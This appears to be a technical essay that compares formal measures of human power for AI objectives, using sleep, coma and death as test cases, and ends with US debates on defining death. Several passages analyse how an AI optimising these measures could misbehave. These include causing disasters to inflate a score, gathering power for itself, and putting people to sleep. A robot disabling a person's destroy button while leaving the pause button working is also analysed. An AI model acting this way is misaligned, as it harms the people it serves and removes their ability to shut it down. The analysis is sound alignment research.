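POWER(asleep) = 0.5 × (1 − γ⁸) + 0.8 × γ⁸ = 0.5 + 0.3γ⁸

At γ = 0.99 this is about 0.777. Replacing the 8 with the number of hours before waking gives the score for a longer incapacity.

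| State | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| Asleep for 8 hours | 0.777 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| In a coma for 30 days | 0.500 | 0.779 | 0.8 |
| In a coma for ten years | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.8 |
| Dead | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Before rounding, everyone who will wake scores higher than the dead. The dead score 0.5 instead of zero because a person with no choices still gets an average reward by luck. Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding 10 to every reward would add 10 to every score.

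### Why the cost of sleep disappears

Turner and colleagues prove a general limit on how much POWER can differ between neighbouring states. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

Their Proposition 5.5 implies that someone who can fall asleep for an hour and be sure of waking loses at most 0.01 POWER when γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1.

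The proposition doesn't cover an eight-hour sleep, because the sleeper can't wake in one step. But its proof uses an inequality that relates an agent's POWER now to its POWER one step later. Applying that inequality n times shows that someone who is certain to wake after n steps loses at most (c − b)(1 − γⁿ) in POWER. For eight hours at γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.077, and the actual loss in the example is 0.023.

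As γ approaches 1, so does γⁿ, and the limit on the loss shrinks to zero for any fixed n. A wait of known length matters less because later hours count for nearly as much as earlier ones, and there are infinitely many of them. A dead person never returns to the waking state, so this limit doesn't apply to death, and the loss stays at 0.3. This separates sleep from death as sharply as possible, but it also means that a ten-year coma counts as no loss.

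Real lives end, unlike the towns in the example, which last for ever. Suppose everyone, awake or asleep, has the same small chance of dying each hour, low enough to leave them 40 years on average. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the living then falls towards 0.5, because almost all of an endless future comes after death. The loss of POWER from incapacity, as a fraction of the loss from death, approaches a more useful value. A night's sleep reduces POWER by about one 44,000th as much as death does, a 30-day coma by about one 490th as much, and a ten-year coma by about 22 per cent as much. These fractions roughly match the share of remaining life that the person loses, and they seem closer to ordinary judgement than any that a discount factor produced. An assistant could use them by leaving out the normalising factor, (1 − γ)/γ, which would otherwise shrink the differences between states to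 zero.

### Which goals go into the average

POWER's goal prior is its distribution of reward functions, and changing that distribution can change how states rank. Turner and colleagues note that if the only possible reward is for being in the dead state, that state has the highest possible POWER. With a reward of 1 for each hour of being dead, a dead person scores 1, as does an awake person who is able to die within the hour. A sleeper who has to wake up first scores 0.92.

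A designer could try to avoid this by drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. If the average draw is m and the best of four draws averages M, the sleeper's POWER is m + γ⁸(M − m) and the dead person's is m. The sleeper scores higher under any distribution in which rewards vary.

But treating states alike has the same faults as counting options. The poisoned person with eight rooms to die in has a POWER of 8/9, higher than the 0.8 of the healthy person with four towns. POWER also depends on how much detail each state contains. If each state includes the hour, a year in a town passes through thousands of states, each with its own random reward, and the high and low rewards average out. At γ = 0.99, this lowers the awake person's POWER from 0.8 to about 0.52, barely higher than a corpse's.

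Filan raised a similar point with Turner about attainable utility, arguing that random goals about the position of every molecule in a room would protect nothing people care about. Turner answered that the goals should have the same form as the useful ones, for instance by referring to objects. This again relies on knowing what people generally want.

Turner and colleagues try to depend less on one distribution by proving results that hold for "most" distributions. They take any distribution and rearrange which states get which rewards in every possible way. One state has more POWER than another for most distributions if, whatever distribution they start from, at least as many rearrangements favour the first state as favour the second. They compare this count to a vote.

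The common example has 14 states: eight hours of sleep, being awake and undecided, the four towns, and death. Giving a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the others produces 14 possible reward functions. At γ = 0.99, twelve of them give the sleeper more POWER than the dead person, one gives them equal POWER, and only one gives the dead person more.

Now suppose the reward is 0 in one state and 1 in all the others. The dead person has more POWER in eight of the 14 arrangements, the sleeper has more in one, and five are ties. In those eight, the sleeper has to spend an hour in the bad state before settling in a town, which puts them behind by at most 0.01. In the one that favours the sleeper, the bad state is death, and the difference is the full 1. The vote doesn't weight these differences by size, so the sleeper loses it despite having the higher average.

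This is consistent with the theorems. The theorem that covers the sleeper applies at γ = 1, where an hour in a bad state no longer counts and the sleeper can't lose the vote. The theorem for lower γ requires the sleeper's possible futures to include a copy of the dead person's with the states relabelled. They don't include one, because a dead person stays in one state and a sleeper passes through several.

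Even where the theorems apply, they have two limitations. Turner and colleagues note that counting rearrangements gives each the same weight, although some goals are more likely than others. They also note that such results hold only for pairs, so most rearrangements may rank death below sleep, and most may rank sleep below being awake, without most ranking all three in that order.

### People who can't act on a goal

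POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket wins the jackpot. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* therefore describes a version for imperfect agents. It replaces the best policy for each goal with the one the agent would actually follow, and averages the resulting reward.

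In the appendix's example, an agent can reach five final outcomes, but two of them require one exact action out of an astronomical number. An agent that knows nothing acts at random whatever its goal, so it gets only the average reward, which is 0.5 if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to reach the three easy outcomes, it scores 0.75 on average. If it could find all five, it would score 0.83.

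Someone who can't act on any goal scores 0.5, the same as a dead person, because, like the agent that knows nothing, they behave the same way whatever they might want. A sleeper keeps a score of 0.777 because this version also includes what they will do after waking.

The change matters more for people who are awake but confused. A delirious patient can still sign the papers for a house, so their momentary empowerment is 2 bits and their original POWER is 0.8. If they would pick a town at random, their score under the version for imperfect agents is 0.5. If the delirium will pass in eight hours, an assistant can raise that score to 0.777 by keeping the choice open until then. It therefore has a reason to delay the signing, even without knowing which town the patient would prefer when well.

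*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results about most goals to many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that a change of goal can change the decision. In the paper's example, the results don't apply to a procedure that always picks the same option. A permanently unconscious person fits that description, as does someone who is awake but will never again be able to act on what they want. Both rank the same as a dead person under the version of POWER for imperfect agents.

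To calculate that version for a real person, an assistant would have to predict how they would pursue each goal on the list, including goals they have never had. Turner told Filan that even describing the actions open to a person raises problems he didn't know how to solve.

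## Counting the goals a person can attain, 2024 to 2026

Two newer measures also cover many things a person might want. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published one in 2024 and withdrew it a year later. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, proposed the other in 2025. Their measure counts, on a logarithmic scale, how many goals a person could attain from their present state. Whether it ranks sleep above death depends on seemingly minor choices, such as whether being asleep counts as a goal and whether people who have died stay in the total.

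### Power as a comparison with random values

Harms was trying to define corrigibility, which an AI system has if it helps the people in charge of it correct its mistakes. His definition needed a measure of how much power those people have. Roughly, someone has power over an outcome if it would have turned out worse for them had they acted on someone else's values.

In his formula, values are a function v that gives each possible outcome a number, for instance from −100 to 100. The designer fixes a distribution over possible values that favours simple ones and doesn't depend on what this person actually wants. The calculation draws two sets of values, v and v′, independently from that distribution. If d is the outcome when the person's action follows v, and d′ is the outcome when it follows v′, then

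power = average of v(d) − average of v(d′)

Both terms use v to rate the outcome. In both, anything else about the person that could affect the outcome, such as their facial expression, follows v′.

Harms's example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time, and her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time. Her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. If her orders followed random values, it would be worth 13.3, so her power over dinner is the difference, about 31. Perfectly reliable servants would raise it to about 57. But if the servants ignored her orders and guessed her favourite food from her face, her power would be zero, even though she would eat pizza every night.

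A sleeper has no power under this formula if "action" means what they do now. Nothing they do while asleep changes the outcome, so d and d′ are equally likely to be any given outcome, and the two averages cancel. The same is true of a dead person. The sleeper's actions after waking don't add any power, because the formula varies only the present action and treats later ones as part of the surroundings. Averaging over many possible values therefore doesn't separate sleep from death unless the calculation also accounts for what the person can do later.

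Suppose instead that "action" covers everything the person does in the next nine hours, and that each of the four towns has a random value between −100 and 100. The best of four such values averages 60, while the town that someone with different values would pick averages 0. The sleeper then has a power of 60, and the dead person still has 0. The awake person also has 60 because the formula has no discounting, so this version has the same faults as empowerment with a fixed horizon.

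Harms first scored each moment separately and averaged the scores with equal weight, but he disliked the results. A command given on the first day would bind the AI system forever, and the system might refuse to use up resources in case the person wanted them later. He preferred to put most of the weight on the present. This is worse for a sleeping person, because an assistant that maximizes only the person's power at midnight has no reason to open the window to let out carbon monoxide. Harms listed several gaps in his formula, including that it gives no guidance to a system that believes the person it serves has died.

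### Why Harms withdrew the formula

The formula's second term set a baseline so that someone whose actions made no difference would score exactly zero. In 2025, Harms explained that this term gives a capable AI system a reason to do terrible things.

The four towns illustrate the fault. Suppose the assistant can read a person's values from their face, see which town they choose, and cause a disaster worth −100 under any values. If the choice matches the face, it causes the disaster; otherwise, it gives the person the town they chose. In the first term of the formula, the choice follows v and the face shows v′, so they match only one time in four, and the term is 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 100, or 20. In the second term, both follow v′ and always match, so the term is −100. The person's power is therefore 20 − (−100), or 120, twice as much as with an obedient assistant. But a real person's choices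 and face reflect the same values, so the assistant would cause the disaster every time.

Harms also saw a problem with the obvious repair, which is to drop the second term and maximise the average of v(d). When a person's action doesn't make their values clear, the system does best by doing what would serve most of the values they might hold, and it might gather power for itself until the person makes their wishes clearer.

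An unconscious person can't signal any values, so in the version that considers only present actions, the assistant would choose by average value alone. If the distribution treats all outcomes alike, death has the same average value as life in any of the towns, and the assistant has no reason to keep the person alive. If the distribution gives life a higher average value than death, and one town a slightly higher value than the others, the assistant will save the person and then settle them in that town before they wake. With a nine-hour horizon, it would do better to wait until they wake, because letting them choose is worth 60 on average.

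Harms also described a version that keeps a subtracted term but changes what it compares. This version also gives zero to anyone whose action has no effect. He concluded that the formula was best discarded, except as a cautionary tale.

### From goals to bits

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that subtracts no baseline. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keeps the measure's core and derives most of it from axioms.

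A goal here is a set of states of the world that a person might want, such as all the states in which they live in a particular town. For each goal g, the person has a capability C between 0 and 1. If the world is already in one of the states in g, C is 1. If everything has ended without reaching g, C is 0. In all other cases,

C(s) = γ × expected value of C(s′)

where s′ is the next state. The result is the probability that the world reaches the goal, discounted for each step of waiting. The expected value comes from a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, including their likely mistakes. It also depends on what the assistant itself plans to do, which matters most for people who will wake only if it acts.

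Goal-attainment power adds up these capabilities over all the possible goals, after raising each to a power ζ (zeta), and takes the logarithm:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

If a person can be sure of attaining any one of k goals at once, I is log₂ k, the same as their empowerment in a deterministic world.

In the common example, let the goals be the five final outcomes (the four towns and death), with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2. An awake person can reach any town in an hour, so C is 0.99 for each town and the score is log₂(4 × 0.99²). The sleeper needs nine hours, so 0.99⁹ replaces 0.99. The dead person can't reach any town but has already attained the goal of death, so their score is log₂ 1 = 0.

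| State | C for each town | C for death | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.99 | 0 | 1.97 bits |
| Asleep for 8 hours | 0.91 | 0 | 1.74 bits |
| In a coma for 30 days | 0.0007 | 0 | −18.9 bits |
| Dead | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

This ranks a night's sleep, which lowers the score by 0.23 bits, well above death, but it ranks the 30-day patient far below death. Each hour of delay multiplies every C by 0.99, which the logarithm turns into a fixed deduction of 0.029 bits, so the score can fall without limit. Any incapacity of 68 hours or more therefore ranks below death. At γ = 0.9999, this threshold rises to about 289 days.

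The table treats the towns as the only outcomes a living person can choose. If the person could also choose to die within an hour of being awake, the first two scores would rise to 2.29 and 2.06 bits, but the hourly deduction would stay the same.

### What the axioms fix

Heitzig and Potham wanted to show that the formula isn't arbitrary, so they started with properties that a measure of power should have and worked out which formulas have them. Several of these properties affect how much sleep lowers the measure.

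For C, Heitzig and Potham require that a goal counts fully if the person has already attained it and less than fully if it is still to come, since goals can become irrelevant over time. Some penalty for delay is therefore unavoidable, but the axioms don't require it to be a constant factor γ. They describe the constant factor as a pragmatic choice of the simplest form that satisfies the axioms.

The sum over goals is designed so that the score depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Being dead therefore can't be given less weight as a goal than being in a town. Adding an unattainable goal must leave the score unchanged, and moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise it. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes should also have more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses with four different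 possible results. With ζ = 1, both people would score 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first scores 1 bit and the second scores 0. Favoring reliability in this way requires ζ to be greater than 1.

Under a further axiom, delaying all of a person's goals equally in two situations must not change which situation gives them more power. Together with the other axioms, this leaves only powers of C, such as C². The logarithm follows from the last requirement, that power over two unconnected parts of the world should add up. For example, choosing a town (2 bits) and independently choosing one of four jobs (2 bits) gives 4 bits.

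Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes happens scores log₂ k, and someone with no control over k equally likely outcomes scores −log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret the second case as nature having all the power.

Because C is raised to a power, the measure also can't distinguish delay from unreliability. Eight hours of sleep lower the sleeper's C for every town by 7.7 per cent, the same reduction as a 7.7 per cent risk of failing to reach any town would cause. An assistant that compared only these scores would accept about a 7.7 per cent risk of the person dying in the next hour to keep them awake for the night. A γ of 0.9999 reduces that risk to 0.08 per cent, which is still far too high.

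### Goals that cover every state

A three-day coma scores worse than death only under a choice of goals that Heitzig and Potham don't recommend. They require the goals to cover every state, so that at least one possible goal is already attained whatever state the world is in. This guarantees a score of at least zero. Counting only final outcomes breaks this rule, because no goal then covers being asleep, or being awake and undecided. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge breaking the rule themselves when they compare their measure with empowerment.

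The simplest way to cover every state in the common example is to add two goals, "asleep" and "awake and undecided". All the sleeping hours count as one goal. The sleeper has already attained the first goal, will attain the second in eight hours, and can reach a town an hour later:

log₂(1 + 0.99¹⁶ + 4 × 0.99¹⁸) = 2.38 bits

A dead person still scores 0, as does anyone who will never wake. A sleeper who will eventually wake now scores more than 0, however long the sleep lasts. This fixes the problem with long comas, although at γ = 0.99 the 30-day patient scores less than 0.00001 bits.

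The new goals create a different problem, because the awake person scores only

log₂(1 + 4 × 0.99²) = 2.30 bits

Being asleep raises the score because the sleeper passes through two states on the way to the towns, and both count as goals attained, although the sleeper did nothing to bring them about. In this example, any sleep of up to 11 hours scores higher than being awake, and a one-hour nap scores highest, at 2.54 bits. An assistant that compared these scores would have a reason to put people to sleep.

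This reversal happens because people who are awake in the example can't go to sleep. If they could do so within an hour, "asleep" would also be one of their attainable goals, and their score would be 2.56 bits, higher than any sleeper's. Most people can go to bed when they choose, so ordinary sleep doesn't have to score higher than being awake. The reversal can still occur with states that people can't enter by choice, such as sedation after an operation.

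Splitting sleep into separate hours makes the effect larger. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider making every state its own goal, because whoever writes a list of goals can distort the score by describing some goals in many more variations than others. But if each of the eight sleeping hours is a goal, the sleeper's score rises to 3.54 bits while the awake person in the original example stays at 2.30. A dying patient who has no choices but will pass through ten distinct hourly stages would score 3.19 bits.

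A designer might leave death off the list of goals so that a dead person attains none. This again breaks the coverage rule, and the dead person's score becomes minus infinity, as it does when the score counts options and the dead have none.

A smaller change would be to give death less weight than the other goals. If the goals are the five final outcomes and death has a weight of 0.1, a dead person scores −3.3 bits, and the limit at which a coma becomes worse than death rises from 68 hours to 183. This abandons the rule that all goals count equally, but Heitzig and Potham themselves suggest replacing the plain sum with an average over a changing distribution of goals, as a middle way between an assistant that ignores what people want and one that tries to learn it. Even a fixed weight of 0.1 would assume that most people would rather live.

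The measure already needs some information about people in general. The assistant needs a model of human behaviour to predict what someone would do if they had a given goal, and Heitzig and Potham expect the goals themselves to come from models trained on statistics about what people want. They see this as an advantage because the assistant then needs no data about a particular person's goals. Like Sen's life-expectancy figures, the measure uses what people generally want instead of explicit preferences.

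### Goals that are met whatever the person does

C depends on whether the world will reach a goal, not on whether the person helps bring it about. A person who sleeps for eight hours is a mild example of this.

Suppose a patient is unconscious, and the model will record their state an hour from now only as alive or dead. The three goals are being unconscious, being alive and being dead, and the patient can't affect whether they live or die. If they are certain to survive or certain to die, they score log₂(1 + 0.99²), or 0.99 bits, because dying attains a goal just as surviving does. If the chances are even, they score 0.58 bits. An assistant that considered only this score would rather make the patient's death certain than leave them with an even chance of survival.

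The variance approximation that Du and colleagues used has the opposite fault, because it would favour the even chance over certain survival. Neither method can rank survival above death when the patient has no influence over either. Survival usually scores higher because survivors go on to have choices. If survivors could choose among the four towns an hour later, certain survival would score 2.54 bits, while certain death would still score 0.99.

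The same feature affects people who have died while others live on. States in this measure describe the whole world, and the goals have to cover every state. One possible goal for a woman called Ann might be a new bridge for her town. If the town builds it after she dies, the goal still counts as attained and adds to her score. Suppose that, ignoring discounting, a thousand of Ann's possible goals will come about whatever she does. She then has 1,005 attainable goals if she is alive (the thousand, being alive, and being in any of four towns) and 1,001 if she is dead (the thousand and being dead). The difference in her score is less than 0.01 bits, compared with about 2 bits in the small example.

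Ann still scores higher alive than dead, as she normally would, because a living person can usually let things happen that would happen anyway. But the gap between the two scores shrinks as the model of the world gets more detailed. Counting only goals that concern Ann herself would restore the gap, though someone would have to decide which goals those are.

A designer could also subtract the goals that would be met without the person, as the second term of Harms's formula was meant to do. This makes the score closer to a measure of influence, but it gives the assistant a reason to make things go badly for people who do nothing, because that also raises the score.

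Like the version of POWER for imperfect agents, the measure does detect when people are awake but can't pursue a goal. The delirious patient who would sign for a town at random has a one-in-four chance of getting whichever town they might want. With "awake and undecided" also on the list, they score 0.32 bits, compared with 2.30 for someone who can choose well. If the delirium will pass in eight hours, postponing the signing until then raises the patient's score to 2.12 bits.

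### Combining people and hours

Heitzig and Potham intended the score as one part of an objective for a robot that affects many people over a long time. They first combine all the people at one moment into a single figure, P, and then combine those figures over time into a long-term score, L:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ, summed over time steps

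The quantity inside each sum is large when power is low, so it measures disempowerment. With ξ (xi) set to 1, a person with 0 bits of power contributes 1, a person with 1 bit contributes 1/2, and a person with 2 bits contributes 1/4. The logarithm and the minus sign then convert the total back into bits of power.

This form follows from another set of axioms. The most important is that adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, since the aim is to protect people who have little. As a result, gains to the powerful can't always make up for losses to the weak. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum is above 1 however much the other person gains. With ξ = 2, no gain to three others who start with 1 bit each could make up for that loss.

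Such strong protection would cause problems if sleepers scored zero, as they do on momentary empowerment. Letting someone fall asleep would then take them from 1 bit to 0, and no benefit to one other person with 1 bit could outweigh that loss. But a night's sleep takes away only a small part of goal-attainment power, because this measure counts what people can do after waking.

Of the other two parameters, larger values of η (eta) favour a steady level of power over time, and larger values of ρ (rho) favour certainty. As a side effect, an η above 1 makes one hour with a lot of disempowerment worse than two hours with half as much each, so the robot would prefer people to sleep in shifts rather than all at the same time. An alternative in the appendix to the 2026 paper avoids this by calculating each person's lifetime power before combining people, and its discount factor could reflect a person's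 life expectancy. Heitzig and Potham prefer their original order mainly for practical reasons, including that it gives a figure for everyone's power at a single moment.

The robot then chooses actions with a higher L more often, but not always the action with the highest L, in case the measure leaves out something important about power.

### Locked doors, coma pills and off-switches

The 2025 paper includes a test of a robot in a small simulated world. A person wanted to reach a green square, but a locked door they couldn't open blocked the way. The robot had no information about the green square, and its list of possible goals included every open cell on the grid. Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

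The robot helped without knowing the person's goal, as in the grid of blocks that Du and colleagues used. It received the largest rewards for opening up cells the person couldn't reach before. Because the person was awake and safe throughout, the test supports using the measure to guide the removal of obstacles, but not to protect someone who is unconscious.

In a closer example from the same paper, a robot can give a person a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person in a coma can attain only one goal, staying alive, so they score 0 bits at every later step. Having the pill gives the person one more option, which slightly raises their power. With γ = 0.99 and about 100 goals attainable at first, the robot will hand over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below roughly one in a million per step. The score therefore gives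 the robot a strong reason to prevent permanent comas. But in the common example a dead person also scores 0 bits, so once the person is in the coma, the score gives the robot no reason to keep them alive.

Heitzig and Potham also apply the measure to switching off the robot, where it separates temporary loss from permanent loss. A person might have one button that pauses the robot, removing its help for a while, and another that destroys it, removing its help for good. In most of the cases they examined, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In one calculation, where losing the robot's help reduces a person's power from 100 to 90, the robot leaves the pause button working as long as it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. The two buttons are treated differently because the measure adds up power over time, and a pause affects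 only some of the later steps while destruction affects them all.

### Whether the dead stay in the count

Summing over time separates sleep from death in the same way, but only if the sum includes the time after a person dies.

Suppose one person has 2 bits in each waking hour, ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and both discount factors are 0.99. Each waking hour then adds 1/4 to the total disempowerment, before discounting. Suppose also that each hour of sleep scores 0 bits, which is harsher than the measure requires. An hour asleep and an hour dead then each add 1. The table gives the long-term score, L, for four possible futures. The last column assumes that the calculation counts the moment of death once and then stops.

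| What happens | L if the dead stay in the count | L if the count stops at death |
|---|---|---|
| Stays awake indefinitely | −4.64 | −4.64 |
| Sleeps for 8 hours, then stays awake | −4.94 | −4.94 |
| Dies after 24 waking hours | −6.39 | −2.62 |
| Dies now | −6.64 | 0 |

The measure ranks the four futures correctly if it keeps counting people after they die. The penalty is then 0.3 bits for sleep and 2 bits for immediate death, even though an hour of each looks the same. If the count stops at death, both futures that end in death rank above both that don't, and dying now ranks first. This happens because every hour of life adds some disempowerment, however powerful the person is, and a shorter life has fewer hours to add.

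This follows from the axioms, which require that adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power leave the long-term score unchanged. Stopping the sum early is therefore mathematically the same as assuming that everyone is all-powerful from then on. Removing a dead person from P is likewise the same as treating them as all-powerful. For example, two people with 2 bits each have a combined P of 1 bit. If one dies, P rises to 2 bits if that person is removed from the count, but falls to −0.32 bits if they are kept in with 0 bits.

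Heitzig and Potham don't make this mistake in their own definitions. The set of people is fixed, so nobody leaves it by dying, and a terminal state ends the model for everyone, not for one person. In their examples of permanent loss, such as the coma and the destroyed robot, the final state repeats forever and counts at every step. But someone else might make the mistake when programming the measure. Simulations often end an episode when the person dies, and it would be natural to end a model of the whole world at human extinction. Either choice would make death or extinction, the outcome the designer most wants to avoid, score better than any long life.

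Heitzig and Potham also considered a plain discounted sum of P, but switching to it would help only in small groups. For one person with 2 bits an hour, each extra hour of life would then raise the total. But P falls as the number of people grows, and at 2 bits each it is negative for five or more people, so every extra hour would lower the total again.

When the robot follows L softly, keeping the dead in the count makes its choices depend less on the living, and the effect grows with the number of dead. Suppose that one action leaves a living person with 2 bits an hour and another leaves them with 1. The person's total disempowerment is 25 after the first action and 50 after the second. With the degree of maximisation used in the 2025 experiment, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose the better action as the worse one. If the count also includes ten people who died earlier, each adds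 100 whatever the robot does, so the totals become 1,025 and 1,050. The robot is then only 1.13 times as likely to choose the better action.

A designer could avoid this by resetting the sum at each decision to include everyone alive at that moment, and keeping them in it throughout the forecast even if they die during it. The robot would then gain nothing from a foreseeable death, and people who died long ago would no longer affect its choices. Future generations would still be a problem. If the sum adds people when they are born, each birth increases the total disempowerment, so the robot has a reason to prevent births. If the sum leaves them out, the robot ignores their power until they are born. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach, like theories of welfare, to face such questions of population ethics when it covers very large groups.

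## Incapacity that ends only if someone acts, from 1981 to 2026

A sleeper will wake in the morning whatever the assistant does, but the sedated patient in the common example will wake only if the assistant gives the drug. What the patient can still do therefore depends on someone else's decision. Similarly, whether a hospital patient's stopped heart beats again can depend on whether anyone tries to restart it, and people have argued for decades about whether such a patient is already dead.

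### Cannot and will not

Before modern life support, the heart, lungs and brain failed together, because none of them lasts long without the others. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes how the mechanical ventilator changed this. Machines could keep blood moving in someone whose brain had stopped working, so the moment of death came to depend partly on whether doctors chose to delay or reverse dying.

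The *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, a model law that a US presidential commission backed in 1981, defines death as the "irreversible cessation" of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, but it doesn't define "irreversible". According to Clinton, it is now the law in 37 states. Its drafters mainly wanted every state to have the same rule, so they avoided philosophical questions that might have lost them support.

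The neurologist James Bernat proposed a distinction between irreversible and permanent loss of function in *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010). A loss is irreversible if it cannot be reversed, and permanent if it will not be reversed because the function won't return by itself and nobody will try to restore it.

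Let r be the chance that the best available treatment would restore the function, and let a be the chance that someone gives that treatment. If the function can't return by itself, the chance of recovery is q = r × a. The loss is irreversible when r is zero and permanent when q is zero. Every irreversible loss is therefore permanent, but a loss can also be permanent because no one will give the treatment (a = 0).

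Organ donation after circulatory death depends on this distinction. Doctors withdraw life support from a patient who has no hope of meaningful recovery, wait for the heart to stop, declare death within minutes and remove organs. Resuscitation might still restore some circulation when they declare death, but nobody will attempt it. *Donation after brain circulation determination of death* notes that the concept of death requires irreversible loss, while the doctors' test establishes only permanent loss. The US Institute of Medicine accepted the practice by reading "irreversible" as "permanent", according to *Presumed consent for organ preservation in uncontrolled donation after cardiac death*.

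Bernat defends testing for permanence by arguing that irreversible loss follows rapidly and inevitably once circulation will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. On his view, a doctor who uses this test declares death a little early at worst. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, which calls for a moratorium on such donation, replies that the accuracy a test needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. Declaring death a few minutes early does no harm if the body is then left alone, but a surgeon about to remove organs has to know whether the patient is dead or still dying.

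The permanence standard also has the odd result that whether a patient is dead can depend on whether someone is coming to resuscitate them. If two patients' hearts stopped at the same moment and their bodies are in exactly the same condition, but a resuscitation team is on its way to only one of them, then by this standard that patient isn't dead and the other is.

### The failed revision

In 2020, the Uniform Law Commission, which publishes the Act, began to revise it. A June draft of its *Determination of Death Act* (2023) set out alternative wordings, the first of which kept "irreversible". The drafting committee could not agree, and the commission paused the work indefinitely that year. Clinton points to several pressures on the old wording: doctors can't reliably test every function of the brain, better resuscitation has made "irreversible" harder to apply, and more families are challenging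 diagnoses of brain death in court.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes one such dispute. Doctors in California declared Jahi McMath dead in 2013 because her brain had stopped functioning. She was declared dead again in New Jersey in 2018, this time because her circulation and breathing had stopped.

Transplant surgeons have adopted a procedure that makes the old wording even harder to apply. In normothermic regional perfusion, doctors attach an external pump to a donor minutes after declaring death, so that blood flows through the organs again. In November 2026, NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* reported that the US transplant system had approved its first national policy on the procedure, and that critics said the policy did not resolve the ethical problems.

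The pump shows that someone can restore circulation to part of the body, while the doctors keep blood from reaching the brain. *Extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation dissemination and integration with organ preservation in the USA* describes a dispute about whether this makes them complicit in the death, but maintains that the patient was already dead before the pump started. In the notation above, critics worry that doctors are now actively keeping *a* at zero.

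### A patient who could wake at any time

Bernat's argument doesn't apply to the sedated patient. When a heart has stopped and no one restarts it, the loss soon becomes irreversible. But the drug that reverses sedation would still work on a stable patient after a year, so the assistant can make the loss permanent by withholding the drug, without making it irreversible.

The patients also differ in what they would gain from being rescued. Restarting a donor's heart would return the donor to a condition with no prospect of meaningful recovery. If the donor could never again choose anything, a measure of future options gives the same score before and after death. The philosopher Robert Veatch reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s, arguing that someone who has permanently lost consciousness is dead as a person, even if the body lives on. That view conflicts with the Act, which requires the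 whole brain to stop functioning. The sedated patient would wake to a choice of four towns, so it matters a great deal for them whether the assistant is unable or unwilling to wake them.

Suppose the assistant will decide after eight hours whether to give the drug, and will give it with probability q. If it doesn't, the patient never wakes. The drug always works, so r is 1 and q depends only on the assistant. POWER, which averages how well a person could do under random rewards, is then

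0.5 + 0.3qγ⁸

The patient scores above death whenever q is above zero, and at γ = 0.99, halving the chance of waking halves the margin.

Goal-attainment power gives a different result. If the goals are the final outcomes, they include the four towns, death and now also never waking. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the score is

log₂(3.34q² + 0.85(1 − q)²)

The first term covers the towns and the second covers never waking, which is settled after eight hours. The table compares this with the version Heitzig and Potham recommend, in which the goals cover every state.

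| Chance that the assistant wakes the patient | POWER | Goal-attainment power, final outcomes only | Goal-attainment power, goals covering every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.777 | 1.74 bits | 2.38 bits |
| 50% | 0.638 | 0.07 bits | 1.03 bits |
| 20% | 0.555 | −0.56 bits | 0.22 bits |
| 0% | 0.500 | −0.23 bits | 0 bits |
| Already dead | 0.500 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When only final outcomes count, the patient scores below death if q is less than about 0.48. The patient also scores lower with a 20 per cent chance of waking than with no chance, so an assistant that could offer at most a 20 per cent chance would have a reason to offer none.

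The preference for reliable outcomes causes this. The measure squares each chance, so halving q cuts each town's contribution to a quarter. Setting ζ = 1 would remove the squaring and rank the patient above death at any q over about 0.03, but the axioms rule out ζ = 1. If the goals cover every state, any chance of waking ranks above death, but squaring still makes small chances count for little. A 20 per cent chance of waking is worth 0.22 bits, less than a tenth of the value of certainty.

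A preference for reliability makes sense when the uncertainty comes from the assistant. An assistant that might or might not wake someone should decide, and the measure strongly rewards it for raising q from 50 to 100 per cent. But the assistant can't remove uncertainty that comes from an injury, and there the same squaring makes the patient's remaining chance look hardly worth protecting.

### When the assistant forecasts itself

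All these scores use a forecast of what the assistant will do. If the assistant plans never to give the drug, the patient's POWER is 0.5, the same as a dead person's, even though the drug would cure them.

This need not cause harm if the assistant chooses its whole plan at once. When carbon monoxide enters the room, it compares all the plans, and opening the window and later giving the drug scores best. Harm can result if it treats part of the plan as fixed. For example, if it assumes that nobody will give the drug, opening the window adds nothing to the patient's score.

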